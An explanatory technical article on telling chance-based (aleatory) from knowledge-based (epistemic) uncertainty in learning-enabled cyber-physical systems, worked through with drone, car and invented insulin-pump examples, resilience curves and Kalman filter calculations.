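# Telling aleatory from epistemic uncertainty in learning-enabled cyber-physical systems, and why it matters for resilience

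## Learning-enabled systems, resilience and the two kinds of uncertainty

In a cyber-physical system, computers sense and control a physical process through feedback. Cars, insulin pumps, drones and power grids are common examples. Many of these systems now include a learned component, such as a perception or prediction model, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers call a cyber-physical system with at least one such component a learning-enabled system.

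The outputs of a learned component are uncertain partly because of chance and partly because of ignorance. Uncertainty due to chance is called aleatory (also spelled "aleatoric"). An example is random noise in a sensor reading, which an engineer can't predict however much they study it. Uncertainty due to ignorance is called epistemic. The developers of a car may have had little data on snow, for instance, or the makers of an insulin pump may not know how a particular patient responds to insulin. Engineers who want resilient systems, which stay safe under disturbance and recover from it, have adopted this old distinction because the two kinds of uncertainty seem to call for different measures, such as leaving a margin for noise and filling gaps in knowledge.

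### Once round the loop

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes cyber-physical systems as joining computation, communication, sensing and actuation with physical systems and people. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 186 studies, gives the example of a quadcopter (a four-rotor drone) that must hold a height of ten metres.

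The loop starts with a barometer, whose pressure readings give the drone's height. The readings fluctuate even when the drone is still, so an estimator, usually a filter, smooths them by weighing each new reading against the height implied by the drone's recent motion. The controller compares the estimated height with the target of ten metres and calculates a change of throttle. The motors carry it out, the drone rises or sinks a little, and the barometer takes its next reading. If a gust pushes the drone off its height, the following rounds of the loop correct for it.

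Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a review of resilience and fault tolerance in such systems, writes the same loop as three equations:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

yₖ = h(xₖ, vₖ)

uₖ = π(x̂ₖ, rₖ)

Here k counts the time steps. The true state x (the drone's height and speed) changes according to the physics f, under the command u and a disturbance w such as wind. The sensor's measurement y depends on the true state and on measurement noise v. The controller's rule π sets the next command from the target r and the estimate x̂. The command depends on x only through x̂, so an error in the estimate becomes an error in the motion. In an example from Bulusu, a sound at the resonant frequency of a drone's gyroscope biases its readings, the bias passes through the estimator into the controller, and the drone becomes unstable.

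Nobody knows f and h exactly either. Khan and colleagues point out that designers estimate a drone's mass, drag and motor constants, and that the true values shift as the payload changes or the battery drains.

### When one step is learned

A self-driving car uses the same kind of loop, with more complex components. *Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of resilience in cyber-physical systems, divides the loop into perception, planning and control. Perception turns the output of cameras or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a continuously updated model of the surroundings. Planning uses that model to choose a path, and control translates the path into steering, acceleration and braking within milliseconds.

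Learned components are typically used for perception. Developers collect images, and people label each one, for example as "pedestrian". A training algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often millions or billions of them, to reduce a measure of its errors on those examples. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US experts, explains how this affects safety engineering. Engineers can check a conventional component against a written specification, but a learned component's specification is its set of training examples. That specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an image for every combination of street, weather and light. Safety therefore depends on the assumption that the model's response to a case between two examples will lie between the right answers for those examples.

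The assumption can fail without any visible sign. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. They also say that medical imaging models commonly have higher error rates when a hospital with a different mix of patients adopts them. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike those the model was trained on, and the committee advises against trusting a learned model on such inputs. This advice is hard to follow because existing methods have difficulty determining whether the training data cover a new input.

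Error rates are also a problem. At the end of 2024, the date of the National Academies committee's evidence, the best image recognisers correctly classified 97 percent of the pictures in a standard test, whereas a common requirement for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. The National Academies concluded that machine learning alone could not reach that rate. The rest of the system has to compensate, for instance with a second type of sensor, or with a component that reports its own uncertainty in each case so that the system can react when uncertainty is high.

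### Resilience as a curve

Resilience is the ability to keep critical functions safe under disturbance, and to recover and adapt afterwards. The definition in Bagchi and colleagues is close to this, and their disturbances range from attacks and bad weather to hardware faults and unintended interactions between people and machines. They organise the field around five themes:

- Resilience is a property of the whole system, and vulnerable interactions between sound components can destroy it.
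- Data for learning are expensive and scarce, above all data on failures.
- Designers need verification, testing and redundancy before anything goes wrong.
- Recovery from a disturbance that nobody planned for will rarely be complete, so it should aim at "just good enough" operation that preserves the safety-critical functions.
- The people around the system act only partly rationally, and the design has to reckon with that.

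Ukraine's power grid is one of their examples. After a malware attack in 2015, the country greatly improved the grid's resilience, and in the first phase of the war the grid withstood destruction surprisingly well. Heavier attacks in 2024 and 2025, which drew on knowledge of the earlier defences, cut its generating capacity to about a third of the pre-invasion level. A system that is resilient to one level of disturbance may therefore not be resilient to a higher one.

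Reliability and robustness are narrower ideas, since neither describes what happens once performance has fallen. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, takes its definitions from an international standard. Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions, and robustness is the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. A reliable pump seldom fails in the conditions its makers expected, and a robust one works about as well during exercise as at rest.

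Usage of "resilience" varies. In *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023) treat robustness as one part of resilience and measure robustness by the lowest performance after a disruptive event. They also stress that resilience concerns "unspecific and possibly unforeseen" events, and they trace the idea to the ecologist C. S. Holling, who wrote in 1973 of "the recognition of our ignorance". On this view, ignorance was part of the concept long before control systems used neural networks.

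A curve of performance over time makes the difference measurable. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena, 2026) splits the curve into four stages: plan, absorb, recover and adapt. In the paper's simulated wireless networks, performance is the probability that a data packet arrives. One, two or three of four access points fail 40 seconds into a run and return 20 or 40 seconds later, so the curve runs level, drops, climbs and runs level again. The size of the drop indicates how well the system absorbed the event, and the slope of the climb indicates how fast it recovered. The area between the curve and the normal level combines the two, according to *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024), a review of such measures.

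For safety, the depth and duration of a performance drop need separate attention, because a harmless drop and a harmful one can have the same area. Suppose one system falls steadily from 100 percent performance to 60 over half an hour, stays there for an hour, and recovers steadily over another half hour. Its loss is 600 + 2,400 + 600 = 3,600 percentage-point-minutes. A second system drops at once to 20 percent, stays there for 45 minutes, and then returns at once to normal. Its loss is 80 × 45, also 3,600. If harm begins below 50 percent, only the second system causes harm.

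Adaptation is harder to see in the curve. Strzoda and colleagues merged the "adapt" stage with the "plan" stage because performance after recovery looked the same as before the event. Whether a system or its operators learned anything would show only in the curve for another disturbance.

### Chance and ignorance

"Aleatory" comes from the Latin *alea*, which TU Delft's engineering textbook page *Uncertainty Classification* glosses as the rolling of dice, and "epistemic" comes from the Greek *episteme*, knowledge. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) trace both ideas to the beginnings of probability theory in the seventeenth century. Pascal and Fermat asked how two players should divide the stakes of an interrupted game of chance, whose outcome could differ each time it was played. Shortly afterwards, Pascal treated belief in God as a wager. God either exists or does not, so the uncertainty in this wager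 comes from the bettor's lack of knowledge rather than from variation between trials.

Aleatory uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains, relative to a stated model and its inputs, even if one fully knows the process that generates the data. The stock example is a fair coin, since someone who understands coins perfectly still guesses wrong half the time. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the process, its parameters or its state. TU Delft gives the example of a river with its width measured at only five points over a few kilometres. The width between those points is definite, and more measurements would reduce the uncertainty about it.

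For cyber-physical systems, Bagchi and colleagues illustrate aleatory uncertainty with random fluctuations in a vehicle's sensor readings caused by electronic interference. An engineer can measure the size and frequency of the fluctuations and allow for them, but cannot predict the error in the next reading. Their example of epistemic uncertainty is a patient's physiological state when sensor inputs are missing. The patient's glucose has a definite value, and a working sensor would supply most of the missing information. They also include uncertainty about illnesses that may emerge. This too is epistemic, but a working sensor would not resolve it, because it comes from gaps in medical knowledge of how a disease progresses.

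Either kind of uncertainty can cause the same mistake. When a camera system misidentifies an object, the image may have been ambiguous because the object was distant or the road was foggy, or the training data may have contained few objects of that type. An engineer cannot identify the cause from the wrong label alone.

The survey by Bagchi and colleagues follows the common view that aleatory uncertainty is irreducible, while more data, better models or deeper understanding can reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, disputes parts of this view. Bagchi and colleagues also call quantifying prediction uncertainty fundamental to resilient learning-enabled systems. They state this as a premise, and it is weaker than the claim that separating the two kinds of uncertainty makes a system more resilient.

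### An insulin pump

This example uses an imaginary insulin pump and invented numbers. A sensor under the skin reads the wearer's glucose every five minutes, 288 times a day. Insulin lowers glucose, but it acts slowly and nobody can take a dose back, so the dose has to suit both present and future glucose levels. A learned component therefore predicts glucose 30 minutes, or six readings, ahead. The decision software compares the prediction with a safe range and adjusts the dose, which a small motor delivers. The pump also has a fallback, a simpler and more cautious mode for when a component is not reliable enough to use. Here, the fallback delivers insulin at a fixed rate set by a doctor.

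Suppose the prediction is 100 milligrams per decilitre and the lower safe limit is 70. The designer cannot tell from the prediction alone how likely a dangerous low is. That requires a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible values. Suppose the distribution is a bell curve centred on 100. Its variance, the average squared distance from the centre, measures how widely the values spread. If the variance is 225, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 15, so the limit lies two standard deviations below the centre and the chance of falling under 70 is about 2 percent. If the variance is 900, the prediction is still 100, but the standard deviation is 30 and the chance is about 16 percent.

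The distribution comes from a model: a set of assumptions about how the data arise, with parameters whose values the developers do not know and have to estimate. A very simple model for the pump would be

future glucose = present glucose + a × recent trend − b × active insulin + c × recent carbohydrate + e

The parameters are a, b and c, and e is a random remainder that averages zero. The training data are past records. Each row pairs the quantities on the right with the glucose that the sensor measured half an hour later. Training chooses values of a, b and c that make the prediction errors small across those rows. A neural network has far more parameters and can't be read like this equation, but it also combines assumptions with fitted numbers.

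Even if the developers knew a, b and c exactly and the equation were correct, the outcomes would still vary because of e. That variation is aleatory relative to this model and these inputs. Uncertainty about b, the effect of insulin on this wearer, is epistemic. So is uncertainty about the equation, which leaves out exercise, and about the current glucose level when the sensor has sent no reading for 20 minutes.

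Total predictive uncertainty, the whole spread of the prediction before it is split into parts, covers all of these. A variance of 900 may belong to a wearer with erratic glucose and years of records in the training data, or to a steady wearer who put the pump on yesterday. Both have the same bell curve and the same predicted 16 percent risk of a low.

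## How to decide which kind a source of uncertainty is

A designer cannot tell from a predicted 16 percent risk of low glucose how much of the uncertainty comes from chance and how much from ignorance, so the designer has to sort the sources of uncertainty one at a time. Coin tosses (chance) and unmeasured rivers (ignorance) are easy to sort. Gusts of wind, worn motors and distracted drivers are harder, because each mixes unpredictable variation with facts that somebody could find out.

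### Four steps

1. Name the quantity that is uncertain.
2. State the model and the inputs it uses.
3. List the ways of getting more information.
4. Ask which of them would shrink the uncertainty.

The first step is necessary because we can ask many questions about one device. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) separates uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about a future observation. For the insulin pump, the effect of insulin on the wearer, b, is a parameter. The glucose level in half an hour is a future observation. It is uncertain because we don't know b and because of the random remainder e.

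A small change in the question can also change whether the uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic. Before the pump goes on sale, its makers may ask how strongly insulin will work (b) in a randomly chosen customer. That uncertainty is aleatory because people differ, and the answer would stay uncertain even if the makers knew exactly how b varies across the population. Once a particular person wears the pump, b has a single value that can be learned from that person's records, so the uncertainty is epistemic.

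The second step is to specify which inputs the model uses. The pump's equation uses current glucose, its recent trend, active insulin and recent carbohydrate. The effects of anything else, such as exercise or stress, are included in e unless those four inputs reflect them.

For the third step, Haußmann and colleagues provide a useful checklist that divides epistemic uncertainty into parts with different remedies. Two training runs on the same data can end with different parameters, and better training methods reduce that variation. A small data set leaves the parameters loosely determined, and more data help. If an equation has the wrong form, no amount of data will correct it, and somebody has to replace it. When a system leaves the conditions that its training data covered, more data from the old conditions do not help, but recalibration, expert knowledge or data from the new conditions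 may help. A designer should also add new inputs, for instance from another sensor, to this list of remedies.

The fourth step then gives one of these answers, or a mixture of them:

- The uncertainty is aleatory if it would remain for someone who knew exactly how outcomes vary for the stated inputs. A new input might still reduce it, but adding one changes the model.
- It is epistemic and sample-reducible if more data of the kind already collected would shrink it.
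- It is epistemic and mechanism-reducible if it would shrink only with data obtained in a different way or place.

The two kinds of reducibility come from *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026). Both concern only data, but better training and better equations can reduce epistemic uncertainty without new data.

Here are the four steps applied to common sources of uncertainty in cyber-physical systems:

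| Source | Uncertain quantity | What would shrink the uncertainty | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbances | Force of the next gust on a drone | Nothing, with the present inputs | Aleatory |
| Disturbances | How often strong gusts occur at a site | More wind records from the site | Sample-reducible |
| Wear | Present friction in one robot's joint | A test of that joint, not more records from new robots | Mechanism-reducible |
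| Unknown parameters | A drone's drag | More records of ordinary flights | Sample-reducible |
| Scarce training data | Right label for a rare type of vehicle | More images from the same roads | Sample-reducible |
| Changed conditions | Right label for an object in fog, after training on clear days | Images taken in fog | Mechanism-reducible |
| Human behaviour | How soon a driver will brake after the next warning | Records of this driver's reactions, up to a point | Partly aleatory, partly epistemic |
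| Incomplete requirements | What a car should do in a case its specification omits | An answer from the people responsible | Mechanism-reducible, if somebody knows the answer |

Disturbances need two rows because they are random and engineers have only limited records of them. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind loads on a building. The load is random, but engineers estimate its long-term statistics from historical data, and the estimate improves as the data accumulate.

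Human behaviour is similar. Khan and colleagues describe research in which mind-wandering affected how drivers braked in partly automated cars. Records can reveal a driver's typical reaction time, but individual reactions vary around it. Data from a camera that detects inattention would explain some of this variation, but that data would be a new input.

Uncertainty about requirements fits the aleatory-epistemic distinction least well. If a client knows what the car should do and nobody has asked, the engineers' uncertainty is epistemic. If nobody has decided what the car should do, there is no fact to discover, and the uncertainty ends when somebody decides.

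### Why the label depends on the model

In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, a paper on structural safety, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. This pragmatic definition is useful to engineers because it directly identifies the uncertainties worth trying to reduce. However, two competent modellers can label the same uncertainty differently because one has thought of a measurement that the other has not. In *Position*, a critique of the distinction in machine learning, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) list seven schools of thought about the two terms. In the one they associate with Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, practitioners use the terms to communicate which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

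Whether a source of uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic can depend on what the model includes. Haußmann and colleagues point out that a rolling die obeys deterministic laws, so its result is random only in models that leave out the details of the throw. They make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay, which standard physics treats as random under any model.

For larger objects, the modeller can usually choose between a deterministic and a probabilistic model. Gansch and Adee (2020), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, illustrate this with an imaginary universe of two planets. One model uses Newton's laws and the planets' starting positions and velocities to calculate every later position exactly. The other uses many recorded positions to calculate the probability of finding a planet in a given part of space. Both models are valid, but a planet's position at a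 given moment is fully predictable in the first and aleatory in the second.

In learned components, the choice of inputs has the same effect. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) describe two classes of objects that overlap when a model uses only one feature of each object. Even the best possible model cannot classify objects in the overlap with certainty. Adding a second feature separates the classes and removes this uncertainty. They add that extra features generally lower aleatory uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

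The pump example illustrates both effects, again with invented numbers. Suppose the variance of e is 225, and the wearer is physically active in half of the recorded half-hours. Activity lowers glucose by 20 milligrams per decilitre, so active and restful periods each lie 10 from the overall average, and activity accounts for 10² = 100 of the 225. While the model has no information about activity, all 225 is aleatory. With a step counter, the model can distinguish active from restful periods, and the aleatory variance falls to 125.

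The designer must now estimate a new parameter, the effect of activity. Assuming the other parameters are known, the difference between the averages of four active and four restful half-hours has a variance of 125/4 + 125/4 = 62.5, which is a standard deviation of about 8 on a true effect of 20. With a hundred of each, the variance falls to 2.5 and the standard deviation to about 1.6. The step counter has therefore converted some aleatory uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty that a few weeks of records largely remove.

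Under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition, the scatter due to activity becomes epistemic as soon as the designer thinks of adding a step counter. If the definition instead holds the model's inputs fixed, the scatter stays aleatory until the pump has a step counter. The disagreement does no harm as long as the designer records the model, its inputs and the possible new sensor next to the label "aleatory" or "epistemic".

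A more troublesome disagreement concerns models that are too simple. Suppose an outcome is exactly the square of an input, and the input takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, so the outcomes are 1, 0 and 1. The best-fitting straight line is flat at 2/3, and its average squared error is 2/9 however much data one collects. Kirchhof and colleagues report that one school counts this error as aleatory, because no straight line can do better, while another counts it as epistemic, because a curve would remove it. The second view fits the procedure better, since someone who knew the true relation would make no error. It is also safer for a designer. Kirchhof and colleagues warn that practitioners who label an uncertainty aleatory may miss the chance to reduce it with a richer model.

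*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two kinds of uncertainty, argues that the problem is minor because large neural networks can approximate almost any relation, so the error from a wrong model shape disappears when the model is flexible enough. Hüllermeier and Waegeman agree that this error essentially disappears, but they note that flexible models tend to have high uncertainty about which of the many possible relations is right, especially when data are sparse.

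### When more of the same data cannot help

Young constructed an example in which the uncertainty is plainly epistemic, yet no amount of training data reduces it. A fair coin, tossed once in secret, sets a switch to 0 or 1. In region A, each label is a fresh toss of another fair coin, independent of the switch. In region B, every label equals the switch. The task is to predict a label in B, but all the training data come from A.

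None of the uncertainty is aleatory, because someone who knew the position of the switch would predict the label perfectly. One label from B removes this uncertainty, but even a million labels from A leave the odds at fifty-fifty.

A similar problem could arise with an insulin pump. Some wearers' glucose might drop sharply during hard exercise while others' does not, even though the two groups look identical on quiet days. A year of quiet-day records would not show which group a wearer belongs to, but one supervised training session might.

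Real data are rarely as uninformative as the labels from region A. Quiet days usually carry some information about active ones, and a training set may include a few examples from the region that matters. Young extended the example to cover the second possibility. If even a small share of the training data comes from B, more data will eventually resolve the uncertainty, but the number of examples required grows as that share shrinks. If the share is one in 10,000, a data set of 1,000 examples has a 90 percent chance of containing none from B. For a developer with a limited budget, the uncertainty is then mechanism-reducible in practice, and it makes sense to collect data from region B deliberately.

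### A definition and a measure in conflict

The example exposes a conflict between a common definition of epistemic uncertainty and the standard way of measuring it. Young takes the definition from a much-cited 2017 paper by Kendall and Gal, who called epistemic uncertainty "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". Developers usually take "data" to mean more training data.

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. It is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. If the forecaster learned the hidden facts, such as the true parameters or the position of the switch, the entropy of the outcome would fall on average. Researchers use this average fall, called the mutual information between the hidden facts and the outcome, as the measure of epistemic uncertainty and count the remaining entropy as aleatory.

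In the two-region example, the label in B has one bit of entropy before anyone reveals the switch and zero afterwards. The whole bit is therefore epistemic under the measure. But more training data never remove any of it, so it can't be epistemic under the definition. It would have to be aleatory, yet the measure gives an aleatory part of zero. Young concludes that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

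The proposed solution is to ask which ways of collecting data would reduce an uncertainty, rather than whether it is reducible. Total uncertainty then has three parts. The aleatory part would remain even if the hidden facts were known. The sample-reducible part is the epistemic uncertainty that unlimited data of the present kind would remove. The mechanism-reducible part is what other ways of collecting data could remove after that.

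A noisy version of the example contains two of these parts. Suppose labels in B match the switch only 90 percent of the time. The one bit of uncertainty then divides into 0.47 bits of aleatory uncertainty and 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty, and all of the epistemic part is mechanism-reducible. Labels from A leave both numbers unchanged. One label from B cuts the epistemic part to 0.21 bits on average, and a second cuts it to 0.12. The aleatory part stays at 0.47 bits however many labels one collects.

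More data of the same kind can even raise the epistemic part, so a developer cannot count on that part to shrink as a data set grows. Young simulated two hypotheses that make identical predictions within the range of the training data and different ones outside it. For a point outside the range, the mutual information rose by about a quarter as the number of training examples grew from 2 to 32. The extra examples sharpened each hypothesis's prediction for that point, so the outcome there depended more clearly on which hypothesis was true. The rise was tiny in absolute terms, and it does not mean the extra examples made predictions worse.

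This suggests a partial check for the fourth step. If the epistemic part clearly falls as more data of the same kind are added, at least some of it was sample-reducible. If it stays flat, the result is harder to interpret, because slow learning can look the same as no learning. The check also requires a trustworthy estimate of the epistemic part. In Young's view, disagreement within an ensemble (several models trained for the same task) does not provide one.

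Defenders of the old definition can reply that "reducible" meant reducible in principle, by some kind of information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that additional information can "in principle" reduce uncertainty caused by ignorance, and their example is a person who does not know whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A Swahili dictionary would help this person, though reading more English would not. The uncertainty is therefore mechanism-reducible, and they call it epistemic.

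Young accepts that this reading removes the contradiction, because if any source of data is allowed, the definition and the measure agree. But on this reading, "epistemic" does not by itself mean that more training data will help, as much engineering practice assumes. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more examples from the same source. Some researchers validate an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it shrinks as the data set grows, and at least one widely used method builds this shrinkage into its formula. Young's objection to these practices holds whatever their authors meant by "reducible". An engineer who reports epistemic uncertainty should therefore also report which data would reduce it.

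### What the model leaves out altogether

All four steps apply only to uncertainties that somebody has thought of. For the rest, Gansch and Adee propose a third category beside aleatory and epistemic, called ontological uncertainty, in which the model completely omits a relevant aspect of the system.

In Gansch and Adee's two-planet universe, suppose first that the planets are lumpy rather than uniform. Newton's laws still hold, but a model that treats each planet as a point is slightly inaccurate. This uncertainty is epistemic, because the modeller knows about it and could reduce it by measuring how the mass is distributed. Now suppose a third planet, which nobody had observed, makes the two planets move in a way that contradicts the model. Until then, the possibility of a third planet was an ontological uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, Gansch and Adee link epistemic uncertainty to a model's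 accuracy and ontological uncertainty to its correctness. They also suggest going by how surprising a new observation is.

The boundary between epistemic uncertainty and unknown unknowns is blurred. If epistemic uncertainty means missing knowledge of the process, its parameters or its state, then it includes a modeller's ignorance of a third planet in a system modelled with two. One observation of that planet would make its mass and position ordinary unknowns to measure. The difference is whether the modeller is aware of the gap, which can change without any change in the physical system.

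The category is still useful because the calculations leave out this kind of uncertainty. A model of two planets assigns no probability to the effects of a third. Likewise, an image recogniser with a fixed list of labels typically divides all the probability among them, so it gives a new type of vehicle one of the old labels. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention practical problems in which new classes emerge over time, and they doubt that anyone can reduce predictive uncertainty when something completely unpredictable may happen. For example, one can estimate a coin's bias from repeated tosses, but not if somebody may swap the coin between tosses.

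Gansch and Adee argue for treating ontological uncertainty as a separate category mainly because it needs different measures. Redundant sensors and components that report their own uncertainty can hardly cope with something that no one considered when designing them. Gansch and Adee think observation in the field after release is better suited, and they want the safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) to address ontological uncertainty explicitly. A designer can follow this advice without accepting a third kind of uncertainty. In the procedure, ontological uncertainty corresponds to rows missing from the table, so the designer needs a way to find missing rows as well as label existing ones.

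Suppose a common medicine makes the pump's glucose sensor read too high, and the designers have never heard of the effect. Neither the aleatory nor the epistemic part of their variance includes it. After the first reports from wearers, they can add a row for the size of the error, and a laboratory test would reduce their uncertainty about it.

### How engineers describe uncertainty in practice

Engineers rarely begin with the distinction between chance and ignorance. In their November 2026 survey of 186 studies, Khan and colleagues found 16 types of uncertainty, most of them named after the part of the system or its surroundings that is affected. A study could count towards several types. These were the most common:

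| Type of uncertainty | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and specification | 89 | 48% |
| Environment | 53 | 28% |
| Model (epistemic) | 53 | 28% |
| Probabilistic (aleatory) | 48 | 26% |
| Dynamics of the physical process | 48 | 26% |
| Context during operation | 45 | 24% |
| Faults and reliability | 44 | 24% |

The most common type is doubt about whether a system meets its safety goals when the evidence is incomplete or the requirements are ambiguous. Such doubt can result from chance or ignorance in any part of the system. Types that matter especially for learned components were less common. Uncertainty about data, including inputs unlike the training data, appeared in 24 studies, and uncertainty about whether simulation results carry over to the real world in 16.

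Khan and colleagues also grouped the sources of uncertainty. The environment and physical processes appeared in 108 studies, data and sensing in 66, limits of knowledge and models in 61, and communication and infrastructure also in 61. Human factors appeared in 44, cyberattacks in 42, requirements and testing in 30, and changing workloads and resources in 21.

Neither list translates directly into aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Khan and colleagues treat uncertainty about the environment as aleatory when it reflects variable weather or traffic, and as epistemic when engineers have modelled or tested those conditions inadequately. Of the 53 studies of environmental uncertainty they counted, 18 also dealt with aleatory uncertainty and 12 with model uncertainty. An engineer who knows only that a problem comes from the weather therefore cannot decide whether to collect more data.

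The counts give only a rough picture. A single author did the initial coding for each research question, mostly from abstracts when identifying types, although all the authors helped refine and check the categories. The survey concentrated on software engineering journals and conferences, and some of its totals differ slightly between parts. The broad pattern is unlikely to depend on these details, and other work supports it. In *Surveying Uncertainty Representation*, Mäkelburg, Perez-Palacin and colleagues (2025) found that researchers classify uncertainty in cyber-physical systems by its location, source and type, using competing schemes. For example, "occurrence uncertainty" means doubt about whether an event will happen in one scheme and doubt about whether a thing exists in another.

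Terms from measurement science can also mislead. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give "statistical" as another name for aleatory and "systematic" for epistemic. Haußmann and colleagues warn against equating these terms, because physicists call an uncertainty statistical when it shrinks with more data. If a manufacturer estimates a failure rate from a year of returned pumps, the statistical error of the estimate shrinks as more pumps come back, so that error is epistemic. When a particular pump will fail may still be a matter of chance.

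Khan and colleagues call for a shared glossary with explicit rules for drawing such boundaries, including the one between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. The existing lists already help with the first of the four steps, because a designer who goes through them, from gusts and worn parts to delayed messages and distracted operators, is less likely to leave out a source. To decide which kind each source is, the designer still needs a stated model and a list of the data that somebody could collect.

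## Sensor noise and missing data worked through

Sensor noise is the standard example of aleatory uncertainty, and a missing sensor input is a common example of epistemic uncertainty. Bagchi and colleagues use both examples, and *Analysis and Design of Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinto, 2023) likewise describes measurement noise as inherent and irreducible. The labels fit the error in a single reading and the value a broken sensor failed to send. But an insulin pump sets its dose from an estimate of the wearer's glucose, and the uncertainty of that estimate is harder to label, because more readings reduce the error caused by noise, and the uncertainty added during a gap in the readings comes largely from chance.

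### The Kalman filter

Engineers often use a Kalman filter to estimate a changing quantity from noisy readings. The filter stores a best estimate and the variance of its error, and it updates both in two steps whenever a reading is due. The prediction step carries the estimate forward and raises the variance, because the quantity may have changed since the last reading. The correction step moves the estimate part of the way towards the new reading and lowers the variance. The more uncertain the prediction is relative to the sensor noise, the further the estimate moves.

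In this invented example, the random errors in the pump's glucose readings have a standard deviation of 10 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), or a variance of 100. The wearer's glucose also drifts randomly between readings, with a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL, or a variance of 25. The latest estimate is 110 mg/dL, with a variance of 39.

- Prediction: the drift is as likely to be upwards as downwards, so the estimate stays at 110. The variances of independent errors add up, so the variance rises to 39 + 25 = 64.
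- Correction: the sensor reads 120. The filter gives this reading a weight of 64/(64 + 100) = 0.39, so the estimate moves to 110 + 0.39 × 10 = 113.9. The variance falls to 64 × 100/(64 + 100) = 39.

The variance has returned to its starting value because each reading removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds. The error of the pump's estimate therefore settles at √39, or about 6.2 mg/dL, and falls no further however long the pump runs. This is smaller than the error of 10 mg/dL in a single reading. If glucose did not drift, the error would approach zero as the readings accumulated.

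*“Smart” Continuous Glucose Monitoring Sensors* (Sparacino, Facchinetti and Cobelli, 2010) describes a filter of this type for real glucose sensors. It estimates the noise variance for each recording from an initial stretch of data. Two recordings from the same model of sensor gave noise variances of 21.4 and 1.8. A designer therefore has to learn the amount of noise, so there is epistemic uncertainty about the size of the aleatory uncertainty. In recordings from 24 people, the filter delayed the signal by about 35 percent less than a moving average that removed a similar amount of noise. A shorter delay allows an earlier warning of low glucose.

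The random error in the next reading is aleatory. The remaining error of 6.2 is epistemic because it comes from incomplete knowledge of the wearer's present glucose, which has a definite value. Haußmann and colleagues also count the error of an estimate based on random events as epistemic.

### When readings stop arriving

If a reading doesn't arrive, the filter runs the prediction step and skips the correction. Each missed reading adds 25 to the variance. After six missed readings, or half an hour, the variance is 39 + 6 × 25 = 189, and the error has grown from about 6.2 to about 13.7 mg/dL.

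Suppose the next reading arrives on time. Five more minutes of drift raise the variance to 214 before the correction. The filter now gives the reading a weight of 0.68 instead of 0.39, because its own prediction has become less reliable. The correction reduces the variance to 68 and the error to about 8.3. Three more readings reduce the error to 6.3, close to its usual level.

All the growth in uncertainty during the gap came from random drift. Before the drift happens, the uncertainty about it is aleatory relative to this model. Afterwards, glucose has a definite value that nobody has seen, so the uncertainty is epistemic, as with a coin that has been tossed but is still covered.

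The figure of 13.7 is accurate only if the model of the drift is accurate. If the wearer's glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it drops by 60 mg/dL during the half-hour gap, more than four times the error the filter reports. A filter that also estimates the trend would follow a steady fall better, but it would still miss a fall that began during the gap.

How much a gap matters also depends on the physical process. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) studies systems in which each reading independently has a fixed probability of getting through a network. Earlier work by Sinopoli and colleagues had shown that the Kalman filter is still the best estimator for such systems if they are linear and have Gaussian noise. But if the probability of arrival is below a critical value, the filter's error grows without limit.

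Suppose a process is unstable, so that any error in the estimate grows by 20 percent per step until a reading corrects it. Each missed reading then multiplies the variance by 1.2² = 1.44. If readings arrive with probability p, long gaps are rare enough to keep the expected variance bounded only when 1.44 × (1 − p) is below 1, which puts the threshold for p at about 31 percent. The drift in the pump example adds a fixed amount to the variance instead of multiplying it, so any constant probability above zero keeps the expected variance bounded, though the bound may still be too high for safe dosing.

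### Noise and bias

So far the sensor's errors have averaged zero. Suppose the sensor also has a bias, a constant error of unknown size. Before the designer checks the sensor, their uncertainty about the bias has a standard deviation of 8 mg/dL, or a variance of 64 (mg/dL)². Glucose now stays steady while the sensor takes its readings, to keep the arithmetic simple.

Averaging 25 readings cuts the variance due to noise from 100 to 100/25 = 4, but leaves the variance due to bias at 64 because every reading contains the same bias. The readings show only the sum of glucose and bias, so we could not separate the two even with a million readings.

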